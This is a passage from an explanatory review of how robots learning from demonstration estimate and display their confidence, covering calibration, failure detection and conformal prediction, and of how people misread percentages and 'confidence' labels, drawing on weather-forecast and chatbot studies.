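# Whether people understand a robot's displayed uncertainty, and what they then expect of its learned behaviour

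## The path from a robot's uncertainty to a person's expectation

Many robots now learn their behaviour from data or from a human teacher, instead of following instructions written by an engineer. Learned behaviour can fail in ways that are hard to foresee, so designers have given robots ways to show how sure they are, such as a percentage on a screen, a phrase like "I think I can do this", a hesitation before a movement, or a question to the person nearby. Research on displayed uncertainty tests whether people understand these signals and can then accurately predict what the robot will do. It draws on robotics for methods of estimating the uncertainty, and on the psychology of human–machine interaction for methods of studying how people interpret the signal.

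Robots of this kind are starting to enter ordinary homes. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a San Francisco company that wants to sell house cleaning by humanoid robots. In September 2026 another company, Figure, tested its model Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes where it had collected no data beforehand. The robot completed 56% of its attempts at tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels. According to *Figure Rented 30 Homes* (Wallstreetcn, 2026), a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job without a safety intervention by a person. A robot with that record is worth trying on the laundry, but its owner would like some warning before each attempt.

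### The cup-shelving example

Suppose the owner of a robot arm on a kitchen counter has taught it to put cups on a shelf by guiding it through the movement a few dozen times with the household's mugs. A guest leaves behind a cup of a shape the arm has never handled. The arm's screen shows "80%", and the gripper moves toward the cup. The owner has a moment to decide whether to stay and watch.

People could read that 80% in at least three ways. It may be the chance that this cup, from where it now stands, reaches the shelf intact. It may be an average over all cups, though the guest's cup is hardly typical. Or it may cover only the grasp and not the placing. If it covers only the grasp, and placing also succeeds 80% of the time once the cup is in the gripper, then the cup reaches the shelf 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. An owner who expected a 20% risk of failure would then face a 36% risk.

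The source of the number also matters. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a robot's internal estimate for the task at hand from its past success rate on a similar task, which they word for users as "4/5 times, or 80% of the time". In the kitchen, a past rate would describe how the robot had done with the household's mugs, while an internal estimate would predict how it will do with the guest's cup. A rate of 80% would be respectable for an unfamiliar object. In *VLaRL* (2026), a real robot stacking cups in colours it had not seen in training succeeded in 22 of 40 trials, and in 25 of 40 with an added module that corrected its movements.

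### Why learned behaviour is harder to predict

The owner in the example used learning from demonstration, which means teaching a robot by showing it the task, here by moving its arm. The robot acquires a learned policy, a rule for choosing the next action that comes from data or teaching instead of being written by hand. Formally, a policy maps states to actions. In this case, it maps a camera image and the positions of the joints to the next movement.

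A programmed arm follows a rule written as text, so an engineer can look up what it will do if the cup stands ten centimetres to the left. The arm may well make exactly the same motion and close its gripper on air, but that failure is predictable. A learned policy has no such text. It returns an action for every image it receives, including images unlike anything in the demonstrations, and the owner has no direct way to work out what that action will be. Watching the arm at work reveals only parts of the rule it has learned. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a move from arms that replayed a recorded motion with slight changes to arms that must extrapolate to new contexts. It identifies the problem as the gap between what the robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned.

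Recent tests show that learned policies extrapolate unevenly. The policy in *KnowDemo* (2026) varied even when it succeeded, putting two pieces of fruit in place in either order, and policies from the same project failed when a microwave or drawer cabinet was far from its position in the training examples. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran 2,331 trials on a real arm with three tasks, including setting a cup upright. They varied the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. Position mattered most, although the table quadrants left out of the demonstrations were only about six inches from those included. When the researchers repeated a trial with everything in the same place, the policy behaved consistently.

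If the kitchen arm behaves like this one, an 80% success rate could mean that it almost always succeeds on four-fifths of the counter and almost always fails on the rest. An owner who sees the arm fail and puts the cup back on the same spot, expecting an 80% chance of success, will probably see it fail again.

Robots' performance falls further when tasks differ more from their training. A robot foundation model is a learned model meant to carry out many tasks on request, including tasks it was never tested on. It is usually a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-GAUGE*, tested 12 of these models and found an average score of 32.9% on tasks close to the training distribution and 7.2% on tasks outside it. One model with a reported 99.1% success rate on LIBERO, an older and familiar benchmark,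 scored 8.0% overall.

### Five steps from estimate to action

The robot arm estimates its chance of success and displays that estimate. The owner reads the display, forms an expectation of what the arm will do, and acts.

Leusmann, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction*, had already drawn a wider circuit, for conversations between people and humanoid robots. Their loop has six stations:

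- the robot's own uncertainty about the world
- its ability to express that uncertainty
- the person's ability to understand the expression
- the person's uncertainty about their own actions
- the person's ability to express that
- the robot's ability to detect it, which closes the loop

The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment. The five steps follow its robot-to-human half but split the person's side more finely, because an owner can understand "80%" correctly and still expect the wrong behaviour from the arm.

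The more certain a system is of an outcome, the higher its confidence. At the estimate step, the owner needs a probability that this attempt will succeed. *VLAConf* (2026) defines this probability as the chance of eventual success given the instruction and everything the sensors have recorded since the attempt began, which before the lift is little more than a view of the cup. The estimate should also be calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) defines this as a match between reported confidence and the rate of success, so that, for example, 80% of the attempts on which the robot reports 80% confidence succeed.

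An estimate of whether a robot will succeed can be wrong because the software reports a different quantity under the same name. A vision-language-action model like the one studied in *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) assigns probabilities to its next small movements. A designer might display these, but a high value means only that the model strongly favours one movement over the alternatives. Godwin points out that a robot can miss its grasp and keep issuing confident actions. In the kitchen, the screen could show 95% while the arm moves to the shelf with nothing in its gripper. Leusmann and colleagues wrote that a robot's uncertainty, unlike a person's, can be measured directly as the prediction accuracy of an action. That may be adequate for software that classifies a gesture, but not for an arm whose success depends on what happens during the next ten seconds.

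A sound estimate can still lose its usefulness when it is displayed. If a robot shows only a percentage, people can't tell which event it refers to, what period it covers or how much damage a failure would do. Suppose the robot's policy has low uncertainty about how to grasp a cup but high uncertainty about which of two spots on the shelf to put it in. A single figure of 80% would hide this difference. Habibian and colleagues describe a teaching method that makes such a difference visible by having the robot show two candidate motions that reach for the same object and then move towards different places. A display can also become outdated. If the number appears only once, before the lift, and the cup then starts to slip, the screen still shows 80%.

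A person who reads the robot's displayed confidence forms a perceived confidence, which is how certain they think the robot is. People can differ over which of the three meanings the number has, and over how strong it is. One owner might read 80% as "almost surely", while another pictures a broken cup in every five. If the arm hesitated instead of showing a number, the owner might also attribute the pause to a slow motor and not recognise it as a signal.

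An owner forms an expectation by combining the displayed number with a mental model, a working picture of what the robot knows, can do and will do. Two people may both understand 80% as four chances in five of success but expect different failures. One may expect the arm to stop short of the cup, while the other expects it to drop the cup on the tiles. How much the 20% chance of failure worries them depends on which failure they expect.

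Malle, Fischer and colleagues (2020), in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, tried to explain why people expect more of robots than they can do. They partly blame the media and misleading design. Another cause, more relevant to the cup, is what they call expanded inferences. Certain skills usually occur together in humans, so people who see a robot perform one assume it has the others. A robot that can tutor a child, for example, may not notice the child choking on a toy, as a human tutor would. Similarly, an owner who watches the arm pick up a mug neatly may assume that it can tell glass from plastic, or a full cup from an empty one.

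A confidence display could feed this habit. Malle and colleagues worry that a robot able to explain its own reasoning would look so sophisticated that people would credit it with self-awareness. An arm that displays its chances of success might similarly lead people to expect that it will notice when things go wrong and stop. Whether a percentage has this effect would need to be tested. Their chapter argues from earlier studies and includes no new measurement of how wide the gap is. But they seem right to doubt the obvious remedy, because a manual listing the arm's limits would have to overcome inferences that people have practised on each other all their lives.

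Finally, the owner stays, walks away, steadies the cup, calls off the attempt or gives the arm another demonstration. In an example from Sheidlower and colleagues, a person can let a robot handle a vase unsupervised if its success rate is very high. If the rate is very low, they may watch closely, teach the robot further or keep it away from the vase.

### Trust and reliance

Reliance is what people do with a system, and it is distinct from the trust they feel or report. The distinction owes much to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, ships' navigation and process plants. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, whereas reliance is a behaviour. In the framework they adopt from social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape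 intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An owner who distrusts the arm may still leave it working unattended because the phone is ringing, and one who trusts it may shelve the cup by hand because that is quicker.

Malle and colleagues treat trust as an expectation, such as that the other party is reliable or sincere. Lee and See's separation is more useful for following a signal through its steps, because it allows for a person whose answers on a trust questionnaire are never reflected in their behaviour.

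Reliance can err in either direction. Misuse is relying on automation where it does not merit it: the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some operators in paper mills did with automatic controllers. Behind many such cases Lee and See see miscalibrated trust, that is, trust higher or lower than the system's actual reliability warrants. (The word "calibration" therefore has two uses in this literature. A robot's confidence is calibrated to its frequency of success; a person's trust is calibrated to what the robot can do.)

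Lee and See argue that the right overall level of trust is not enough. Trust should also have resolution, so that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust, and it should have specificity. An owner with high functional specificity trusts the grasp but watches the placing. One with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust when a wet counter or an odd cup changes the odds. On this view, an owner can't tell from a bare "80%" how much to trust each function or when to adjust that trust. Lee and See had in mind automation with functions and modes that a person could name. A policy that runs straight from camera image to movement may have no separate placing function to distrust, which makes their advice harder to follow than it was in a cockpit. Lee returned to the subject in *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2023), a review that considers increasingly capable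 automation.

A graded signal also does not match the choices open to the person who receives it. Malle and colleagues argue that as cars become more autonomous, drivers at some point become passengers rather than giving up control gradually. Passengers read or nap and cannot take the wheel back in time. Lee and See note that reliance is often more graded than switching a system on or off, and the owner of the arm could half-watch from the doorway. But the owner is either close enough to catch a falling cup or not, so a small change in how confident the robot seems may decide whether anyone is in the room.

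### Misreading a good signal and correctly reading a bad one

If the owner sees 80%, leaves, and comes back to a broken cup, the owner may have misread a sound number, either by treating a one-in-five risk as negligible or by mistaking the chance of a successful grasp for the chance of completing the whole job. Or the owner may have read the number as the designer intended, as a four-in-five chance of success with this cup, while the true chance was nearer one in three because the screen showed the wrong quantity. In both cases trust exceeded capability, and an observer who saw only the outcome would call both overtrust.

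Misreading calls for a clearer display or a better-informed owner, while a bad estimate calls for work on the estimator. Making the display clearer without fixing a bad estimate would do harm, because more people would believe a false number. The two errors can also cancel, since an owner who discounts whatever the arm shows may judge an overconfident robot about right. That owner will start to misjudge the robot once an engineer fixes the estimate.

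The cup may also have broken without anyone making a mistake. Even if the robot's 80% estimate is perfectly calibrated, one in five such attempts fail on average, so a single broken cup is weak evidence that the estimate was wrong or that the owner misunderstood it. To tell these cases apart, a study needs to record how often attempts marked 80% succeed, across many cups and counter positions, and what the owner thought the number referred to before the arm moved. A study that collects only trust ratings, or only counts breakages, has neither record.

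## How a robot estimates its confidence and how understanding is measured

The percentage on the kitchen arm's screen could come from several calculations. Some measure how unfamiliar the scene is, and others measure how ambiguous the request is. An owner who sees only the number will probably read it as the chance that the cup reaches the shelf intact.

### Disagreement among several policies

A designer can train several policies on the same demonstrations, each from a different random starting point, and give them all the same camera image. The policies will output nearly the same movement for the household's mugs, because the demonstrations determine what it should be, but each will extrapolate differently for the guest's cup. The spread of their outputs serves as the robot's uncertainty.

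This spread reflects epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from missing training data and that more demonstrations could remove. It doesn't capture chance events, such as a wet cup slipping from a correct grasp, or mistakes that the policies share. If every demonstration used a mug with a handle, the policies may all reach for a handle that the guest's cup doesn't have. Low disagreement is therefore weaker evidence of success than an owner would probably assume.

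Ensembles also require a lot of computation, since the robot has to run every member. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (2026) describes a less computationally demanding method that estimates the same kind of uncertainty from the internal representations of a single policy. In simulated tasks, it did about as well as a two-policy ensemble at tracking which tasks the robot tended to fail and at choosing when to hand over to a stronger policy. One version computed its scores up to about 50 times faster. However, two policies make the smallest possible ensemble, so the method might not do as well as a larger one.

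### Uncertainty about what the person wants

A robot may grasp objects reliably and still not know what its owner wants. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) describes a robot arm that carries coffee past a laptop and a table. The arm scores each path as R = θ · φ, where φ is a set of path features, such as how much of the path crosses the laptop, and θ is the set of weights the person gives those features. The arm has to infer θ from the person's corrections.

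Suppose the person pushes the arm away from the laptop, which also moves it away from the nearby table. An arm that keeps only its best estimate of the weights θ will avoid both from then on, even if the person would be happy for the coffee to cross the table. Losey and O'Malley use a Kalman filter, a standard procedure for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. Along with the estimate, the filter keeps a covariance, which describes how far the true weights may lie from the estimate. After the push, the arm is confident that it should avoid the laptop but unsure about the table. It can then set up a situation in which the next correction would show whether the person wants it to avoid the table too, or keep clear of the table if no more corrections are coming.

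If the arm now displayed "95% sure", the number would be its confidence about what the person wants. Someone watching it carry coffee past their keyboard would more likely read the number as the chance that the coffee won't spill, which this calculation doesn't measure.

### Conformal prediction and the robot that asks

A robot can ask a question whenever it has more than one plausible option, instead of showing its confidence as a number. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used conformal prediction to decide when the robot should ask. This method turns a model's raw scores into a set of options that contains the right one at a rate the designer chooses in advance.

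In their example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model proposes up to four next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the language model gives each option a probability. These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so the researchers first collect N example scenarios for which they know the correct option. For each one they compute a score,

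κ = 1 − (the model's probability for the correct option),

which is large when the model gave the right answer little credit. They sort the scores and take the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the error rate they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 400 and ε = 0.15, that is the 341st smallest score. If it equals 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Plastic at 0.5 and metal at 0.35 would both stay in, so the robot would ask which bowl the person meant. If only plastic cleared 0.3, it would go ahead.

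If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places when all the scores are ranked. The chance that it is among the first 341 is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cut-off so that this guarantee holds with 99% probability for the particular examples they collected.

The 85% guarantee is an average over scenarios, so a robot could meet it by choosing correctly for nearly all easy requests and half of the hard ones. The guarantee covers only the choice of step, and it assumes that the person answers questions correctly and that the arm can carry out the chosen step. In trials with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. A person who sees the robot start without asking a question may well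 assume that it is confident it will finish, but the guarantee doesn't cover completion.

The robot asked for help in 67% of those kitchen trials. In tests without the physical robot, the researchers swapped in a language model biased towards certain answer letters. The method still reached its target but asked for help in 86% of cases. A robot that asks often may therefore have a poor language model rather than an owner who gives unusually ambiguous instructions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reports fewer questions after training the language model to produce smaller sets of options.

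### Warnings while the arm is moving

A robot can also give a warning during the attempt. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, built a detector called FIPER that combines two signals. One measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. To compute it, they train a small network on images from successful attempts to reproduce the outputs of a fixed network with random weights. The small network does this badly for images unlike those it was trained on, so a larger error indicates a less familiar image.

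FIPER also samples a batch of possible next movements from the policy and computes their entropy, which is high when the movements are scattered and low when they cluster around a few clear options. Variance would be a poor substitute because it would also be high when an arm can grasp a cup equally well from the left or the right, even though the arm is in no difficulty. FIPER raises an alarm only if both signals, summed over a short window, exceed their thresholds.

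Römer and colleagues set the thresholds by conformal prediction, using only successful runs (50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one). This keeps the chance of a false alarm on a new successful run, under familiar conditions, below a level that the designer picks. It does not limit missed failures, because that would require data on failures. An owner would probably assume, wrongly, that the guarantee applies when the arm raises no alarm.

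Across five tasks, two of them on real robots, FIPER flagged 91% of failed attempts, on average 30% of the way through the time allowed. It raised no alarm in 65% of successful attempts. These figures use a type of threshold that lacks the false-alarm guarantee. With a type that has the guarantee, FIPER raised no alarm in 84% of successful attempts, but it flagged only 72% of failed ones and did so later.

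The chance that an alarm signals a real failure depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose the kitchen arm succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts, and the detector raises an alarm in 91% of failures and stays silent in 65% of successes. It would then raise about 18 correct alarms and 28 false ones. Only about 40% of its alarms would precede a failure, so an owner who takes an alarm to mean "this is going to fail" would be wrong more often than right. About 97% of the attempts without an alarm would succeed.

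### A direct estimate of success

*VLAConf* comes closer to the number the owner wants. It assigns a random string of +1s and −1s to every moment in a set of successful demonstrations. A small network then learns to predict each string from the policy's internal representation at that moment. The network can learn the string exactly for a situation that occurs once, but when a situation occurs 100 times with 100 different strings, the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero. On average, the squared size of each predicted entry is 1/n for a situation that occurs n times, so the output works as an inverse count of similar situations in the successful demonstrations. The network also accounts for how far the attempt has progressed, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp and a bad sign after the lift.

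Up to this point the score still measures familiarity. To convert it into a probability, the researchers fit a curve,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(αu − β)),

to attempts whose success or failure they had recorded. Here u is the score summarised over the attempt so far, and the fit determines α and β. This step is called Platt scaling. For two benchmarks with altered scenes and tasks, they refitted the curve to each benchmark before testing. In an unfamiliar kitchen, someone might likewise have to record a batch of successes and failures before the percentage meant much.

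### Confidence that a language model states

A robot that plans with a language model can also state its confidence in words, for example "I'm 90% sure". The model generates this statement as text, and it may not match the probability the model assigned to its answer.

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 openly available models to answer questions and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. On classification tasks, they compared each rating with the model's internal probability for its chosen answer. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It rose to 0.48 when they compared averages for each combination of task, model and prompt. Ratings can therefore look informative when averaged, even though a user can learn very little from the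 rating of a single answer. Zhang and colleagues call stated confidence a lossy channel, because a model that rates nearly everything 9 or 10 hides the differences between its internal probabilities. Adding criticism, approval or even irrelevant remarks to the prompt raised the ratings and weakened their link to the internal probabilities.

Stated confidence can be a better indicator of which model is answering than of whether the answer is correct. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers and asked them to match each one to its writer's age and gender. Average stated confidence ranged from 62% for one model to 88% for another. In five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to whether the match was correct or higher when the match was wrong. In the sixth, Claude Fable 5, confidence had a weak positive correlation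 with correctness (0.12). Lee used only three test items and chose them to run against stereotype, with the youngest writer sounding the most formal, so the result shows that the problem exists in current models but not how common it is.

Small models, which suit a robot with limited computing power, can be extremely overconfident on hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with ten options per question. The models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. On easier tests, their stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as their internal probabilities. A designer who tests a talking robot only on simple requests could therefore miss the problem.

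Still, stated confidence carries some information. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied four models and found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than internal probabilities did. Yet it helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after they accounted for those probabilities. In one model, they also strengthened the internal confidence signal directly, which made the model decline less often; weakening the signal had the opposite effect. If this carries over to robots, "I'm 90% sure" may be a better guide to whether the robot will go ahead than to whether it will succeed. None of these four studies used a robot, and a language model that rates its own plan has no direct measure of how firmly the gripper is holding the cup.

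### Calibration and discrimination

To measure calibration, researchers sort attempts into bins by displayed confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its success rate. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |successₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of attempts in bin m and N is the total. An ECE of 0.10 means that the displayed figures are off by 10 percentage points on average.

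Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure:

AUROC = P(C₊ > C₋) + ½ P(C₊ = C₋)

Here C₊ is the confidence shown for the success and C₋ that for the failure. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

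The two measures can rank the same two displays in opposite orders. Suppose an arm succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts and always displays 80%. Its ECE is 0, which is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5, so the display doesn't help the owner decide which attempts to watch. If the arm instead displayed 95% before each success and 50% before each failure, its AUROC would rise to 1 while its ECE would worsen to 0.14. This second display would be much more useful to the owner, who would only need to learn that 50% means the arm is about to fail.

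The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so a lower score is better. The constant display scores 0.16 and the varying one 0.052.

Real estimators show the same conflict. In *VLAConf*'s simulated tests, a predictor that always gave the average success rate had a lower calibration error (ECE) than the paper's method, 0.017 against 0.062, so choosing a display on calibration error alone would favour one that never changes. However, the constant predictor had an AUROC of 0.500, while the method had one of 0.876.

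The estimates were less accurate on a physical arm. Over 151 attempts at three tasks, the average ECE was 0.10. It was worst, at 0.16, for folding a towel, which the arm managed in half of its attempts. These figures are rough because each task had only about 50 attempts to divide among the bins. The confidence scores could still be useful for deciding when to step in. In simulation, briefly handing control to an expert policy in the 10% of attempts with the most worrying scores raised success from 88.7% to 94.7%. But the researchers picked those attempts using complete recordings, which a robot in the middle of a task doesn't have.

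Accuracy also depends on when the robot displays its estimate. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested confidence scores based on the probabilities of a model's next movements, again in simulation. Calibration improved sharply until about halfway through a task, then later got worse, partly because such scores can stay high after a failure, as Godwin described. A display that appears only before the arm moves, as in the kitchen, would therefore show the estimate when its calibration is relatively poor. Averaging the scores over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced the ECE by up to about 40% for one of the models.

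Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence had a mean ECE of 0.287 in models trained to follow instructions, compared with 0.191 in their base models. Comparing ECEs between papers needs care, because researchers can calculate them differently. When Karmakar and Chatterjee changed only how they normalised their models' internal probabilities, the ECE shifted by 0.149 on average.

### Separating a misreading from a bad estimate

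Calibration and discrimination describe the display. The person's belief adds another possible error, and simple algebra separates the two:

perceived − actual = (perceived − displayed) + (displayed − actual)

Here, "perceived" is the person's belief about the chance of success, "displayed" is the figure on the screen and "actual" is the success rate in such cases. The first bracket is the reading error and the second is the estimation error. Suppose the arm displays 80% but succeeds only 70% of the time:

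| Case | Displayed | Actual | Perceived | Reading error | Estimation error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner reads the number too generously | 80% | 70% | 90% | +10 | +10 | +20 |
| Owner discounts the number | 80% | 70% | 70% | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Same discount after an engineer corrects the estimate | 70% | 70% | 60% | −10 | 0 | −10 |

The owner's discounting cancels the robot's overconfidence, so a survey comparing trust with reliability would show no problem until the engineer corrects the estimate. The owner, still discounting, would then trust the robot too little, and researchers might wrongly blame the correction.

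Errors can cancel across people too. If one participant reads 80% as 90% and another reads it as 70%, the average error is zero even though both are wrong. A study should therefore report the size of each person's error as well as the group average.

All three quantities must also refer to the same event, whether that is a successful grasp or the cup reaching the shelf. Measuring the actual rate takes many attempts. With 20 attempts and a true rate of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points, which is as large as either error in the table. With 200 attempts it falls to about 3 points.

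### Four ways to measure understanding

The most direct way to test whether people can read a robot's display is to ask them what value it is showing. This works for a hesitation, a colour or a phrase, because the researcher knows the underlying estimate and the participant has to infer it. With a percentage, people can repeat the number without understanding it, so it is better to ask how many of 100 cups like this one would reach the shelf intact. The answer also shows which event they think the percentage refers to.

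Researchers can instead ask people to predict what the robot will do next. This comes closer to what an owner needs, but yes-or-no predictions can miss differences in understanding. Suppose the arm succeeds 70% of the time and nothing visible shows in advance when it will fail. A person who knows this does best by predicting success every time, and will be right 70% of the time. A person who thinks the arm never fails will make the same predictions and be right just as often. Asking for a probability distinguishes the two, because the informed person will have an average Brier score of 0.21 and the overconfident one 0.30. For the arm that fails only in one corner of the counter, researchers should vary the cup's position, so that someone who has noticed the pattern can be right more than 70% of the time.

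Reliance shows what people do when something is at stake, but it also depends on how much is at stake. Suppose watching an attempt takes the owner 1 unit of effort and a broken cup is as bad as 10 units. If the owner can always save the cup by watching, watching is worthwhile when the chance of failure times 10 exceeds 1, so the owner should stay whenever they think success is less than 90% likely. An owner who thinks success is 70% likely and one who thinks it is 80% likely will both stay, or both leave if a broken cup matters little enough, so their behaviour won't reveal the difference.

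The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask people how well they understand the robot. Their answers reflect how confident they are in their knowledge, and that confidence can rise while the knowledge stays the same.

### A robot on a rehabilitation ward

In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) tested this on a ward where a mobile robot patrolled patients' rooms day and night for five weeks. The robot alerted nursing staff by phone when it detected a person on the floor, a patient standing alone or a door that should have been open. Thirty-one nurses and nursing assistants completed 105 questionnaires in total, before and after a tutorial and then weekly.

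The questionnaire had six questions about the robot, such as what it does after a closed-door alarm and how it detects a standing person. Each had five possible answers, and objective understanding was the share of correct choices. Participants also rated how sure they were of each answer from 1 to 7, and the researchers rescaled these ratings to between 0 and 1 to measure subjective understanding. They counted a feature as learnable if the participant could have got the relevant information from the tutorial, from working alongside the robot or from pressing a button for an explanation.

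| | Learnable: subjective | Learnable: objective | Unlearnable: subjective | Unlearnable: objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score before the tutorial | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Mean score after the tutorial | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Correlation with hours logged in to the robot's app | +0.62 | +0.10 | +0.30 | −0.40 |

The tutorial results come from the 19 people who answered both times. Both kinds of understanding rose for features that the tutorial explained. For features it left out, people became much surer of their answers, but the small rise in correct answers was not statistically significant. Their score on these features before the tutorial was 0.24, close to the 0.20 expected from random guessing.

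During the deployment, staff who spent more hours logged in were more confident in their answers about unlearnable features, and those answers were more often wrong. For learnable features, the link between hours logged in and correct answers was too weak to distinguish from chance. The associations with time spent working near the robot were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

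The correlations rest on 67 questionnaires, many from the same people in different weeks, so they provide less independent evidence than questionnaires from 67 different people would. Logged-in time is also a rough measure of use. The before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence, and it is enough to distinguish the two kinds of understanding. The questions were about fixed features of the robot, not its chances of success, but a survey asking people whether they understood a confidence display would rely on the same kind of self-rating.

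Gebellí and colleagues also asked participants how they knew each answer. Many who gave a rating from 3 to 5 out of 7 said they had guessed, and this remained common week after week. The researchers suspect that as people grew more comfortable with the robot, they became more confident in all their answers, including first guesses that nothing had corrected.

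## How people read confidence given in numbers, colours and words

An owner who sees "80%" on the kitchen robot arm's screen has to work out what happens 80% of the time. The public has faced a similar question with weather forecasts since 1965, when American media began reporting the chance of rain as a percentage.

### A percentage without its reference class

The probability of a single event, such as "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow", leaves out its reference class, the set of cases the percentage refers to. Meteorologists mean that at least a little rain falls on three out of ten days that follow weather like today's. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities to pick the best and the worst of three interpretations: rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, rain for 30% of the time, or rain in 30% of the region.

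About two-thirds of the New Yorkers took a 30% chance of rain to mean that it would rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Only between a fifth and a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens chose that interpretation, and the most common choice there was that it would rain for 30% of the time. People in all four European cities rated the days interpretation the worst of the three, and one person in Milan called it "most absurd". When participants explained the forecast in their own words, several in New York and Berlin said it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. Some in Amsterdam thought the percentage measured how much rain would fall.

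If a 30% chance of rain refers to days, it may not rain tomorrow at all, but if it refers to time or region, rain is certain and only its timing or location is unknown. People who held different interpretations still gave similar answers about when they would take an umbrella, so asking only about umbrellas would not have revealed the misunderstanding. On average, those who chose days said they would take one once the chance of rain reached 56%, compared with 54% for time and 51% for region.

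Someone reading the kitchen arm's 80% could make the same mistakes, taking it to mean that the cup will get 80% of the way to the shelf or that 80% of the arm's movements will go well. They would then expect a small fault in every attempt, when the designer meant that one attempt in five would fail completely.

Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many took this to mean that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist then began saying that three to five of every ten patients have such problems, which seemed to put patients more at ease. A robot's screen could use the same format: "about 80 of 100 cups like this one reach the shelf intact". That wording states both the event and the group of cups it applies to, although the designer still has to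 decide which cups count as "like this one".

### What chatbot users think "confidence" means

The word "confidence" is also ambiguous. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied factuality indicators, signs next to a chatbot's answer meant to help people judge whether it is true. They first interviewed eight regular AI users, all under 30, and showed them mock-ups of a chat about a drug's side effects. One answer was marked as high confidence and the other as low confidence.

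Some interviewees took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One said that if the chatbot was "very confident", it must have double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during a single interview.

Warren and colleagues illustrate the risk with the label "85% confident". A user who reads it as "already verified" will probably check less than one who reads it as "85% likely correct". This example is the researchers' own; the interviewee was talking about the words "very confident", not a number. A user who reads the label as the share of the answer that is correct mistakes a chance that the whole answer is wrong for a certainty that part of it is. Reading a 30% chance of rain as rain in 30% of the region is a similar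 mistake.

Most of the eight participants preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers felt more exact, even though they disagreed about what the numbers measured. A few found a percentage vague unless the chatbot explained where it came from. Some said they would use the chatbot's confidence to decide how much checking to do themselves, as an owner might use a robot arm's confidence to decide whether to watch it.

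Stated preferences may be a poor guide to what people do. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% rated it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, and 59% said the same of everyday questions. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways they checked an answer. They were more likely to search online or look at the answer's sources.

### High and low confidence in a large experiment

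Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the versions gave a wrong answer. For example, the wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, giving 8 metres per second squared instead of 2.

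The screenshot carried one of these indicators, or none:

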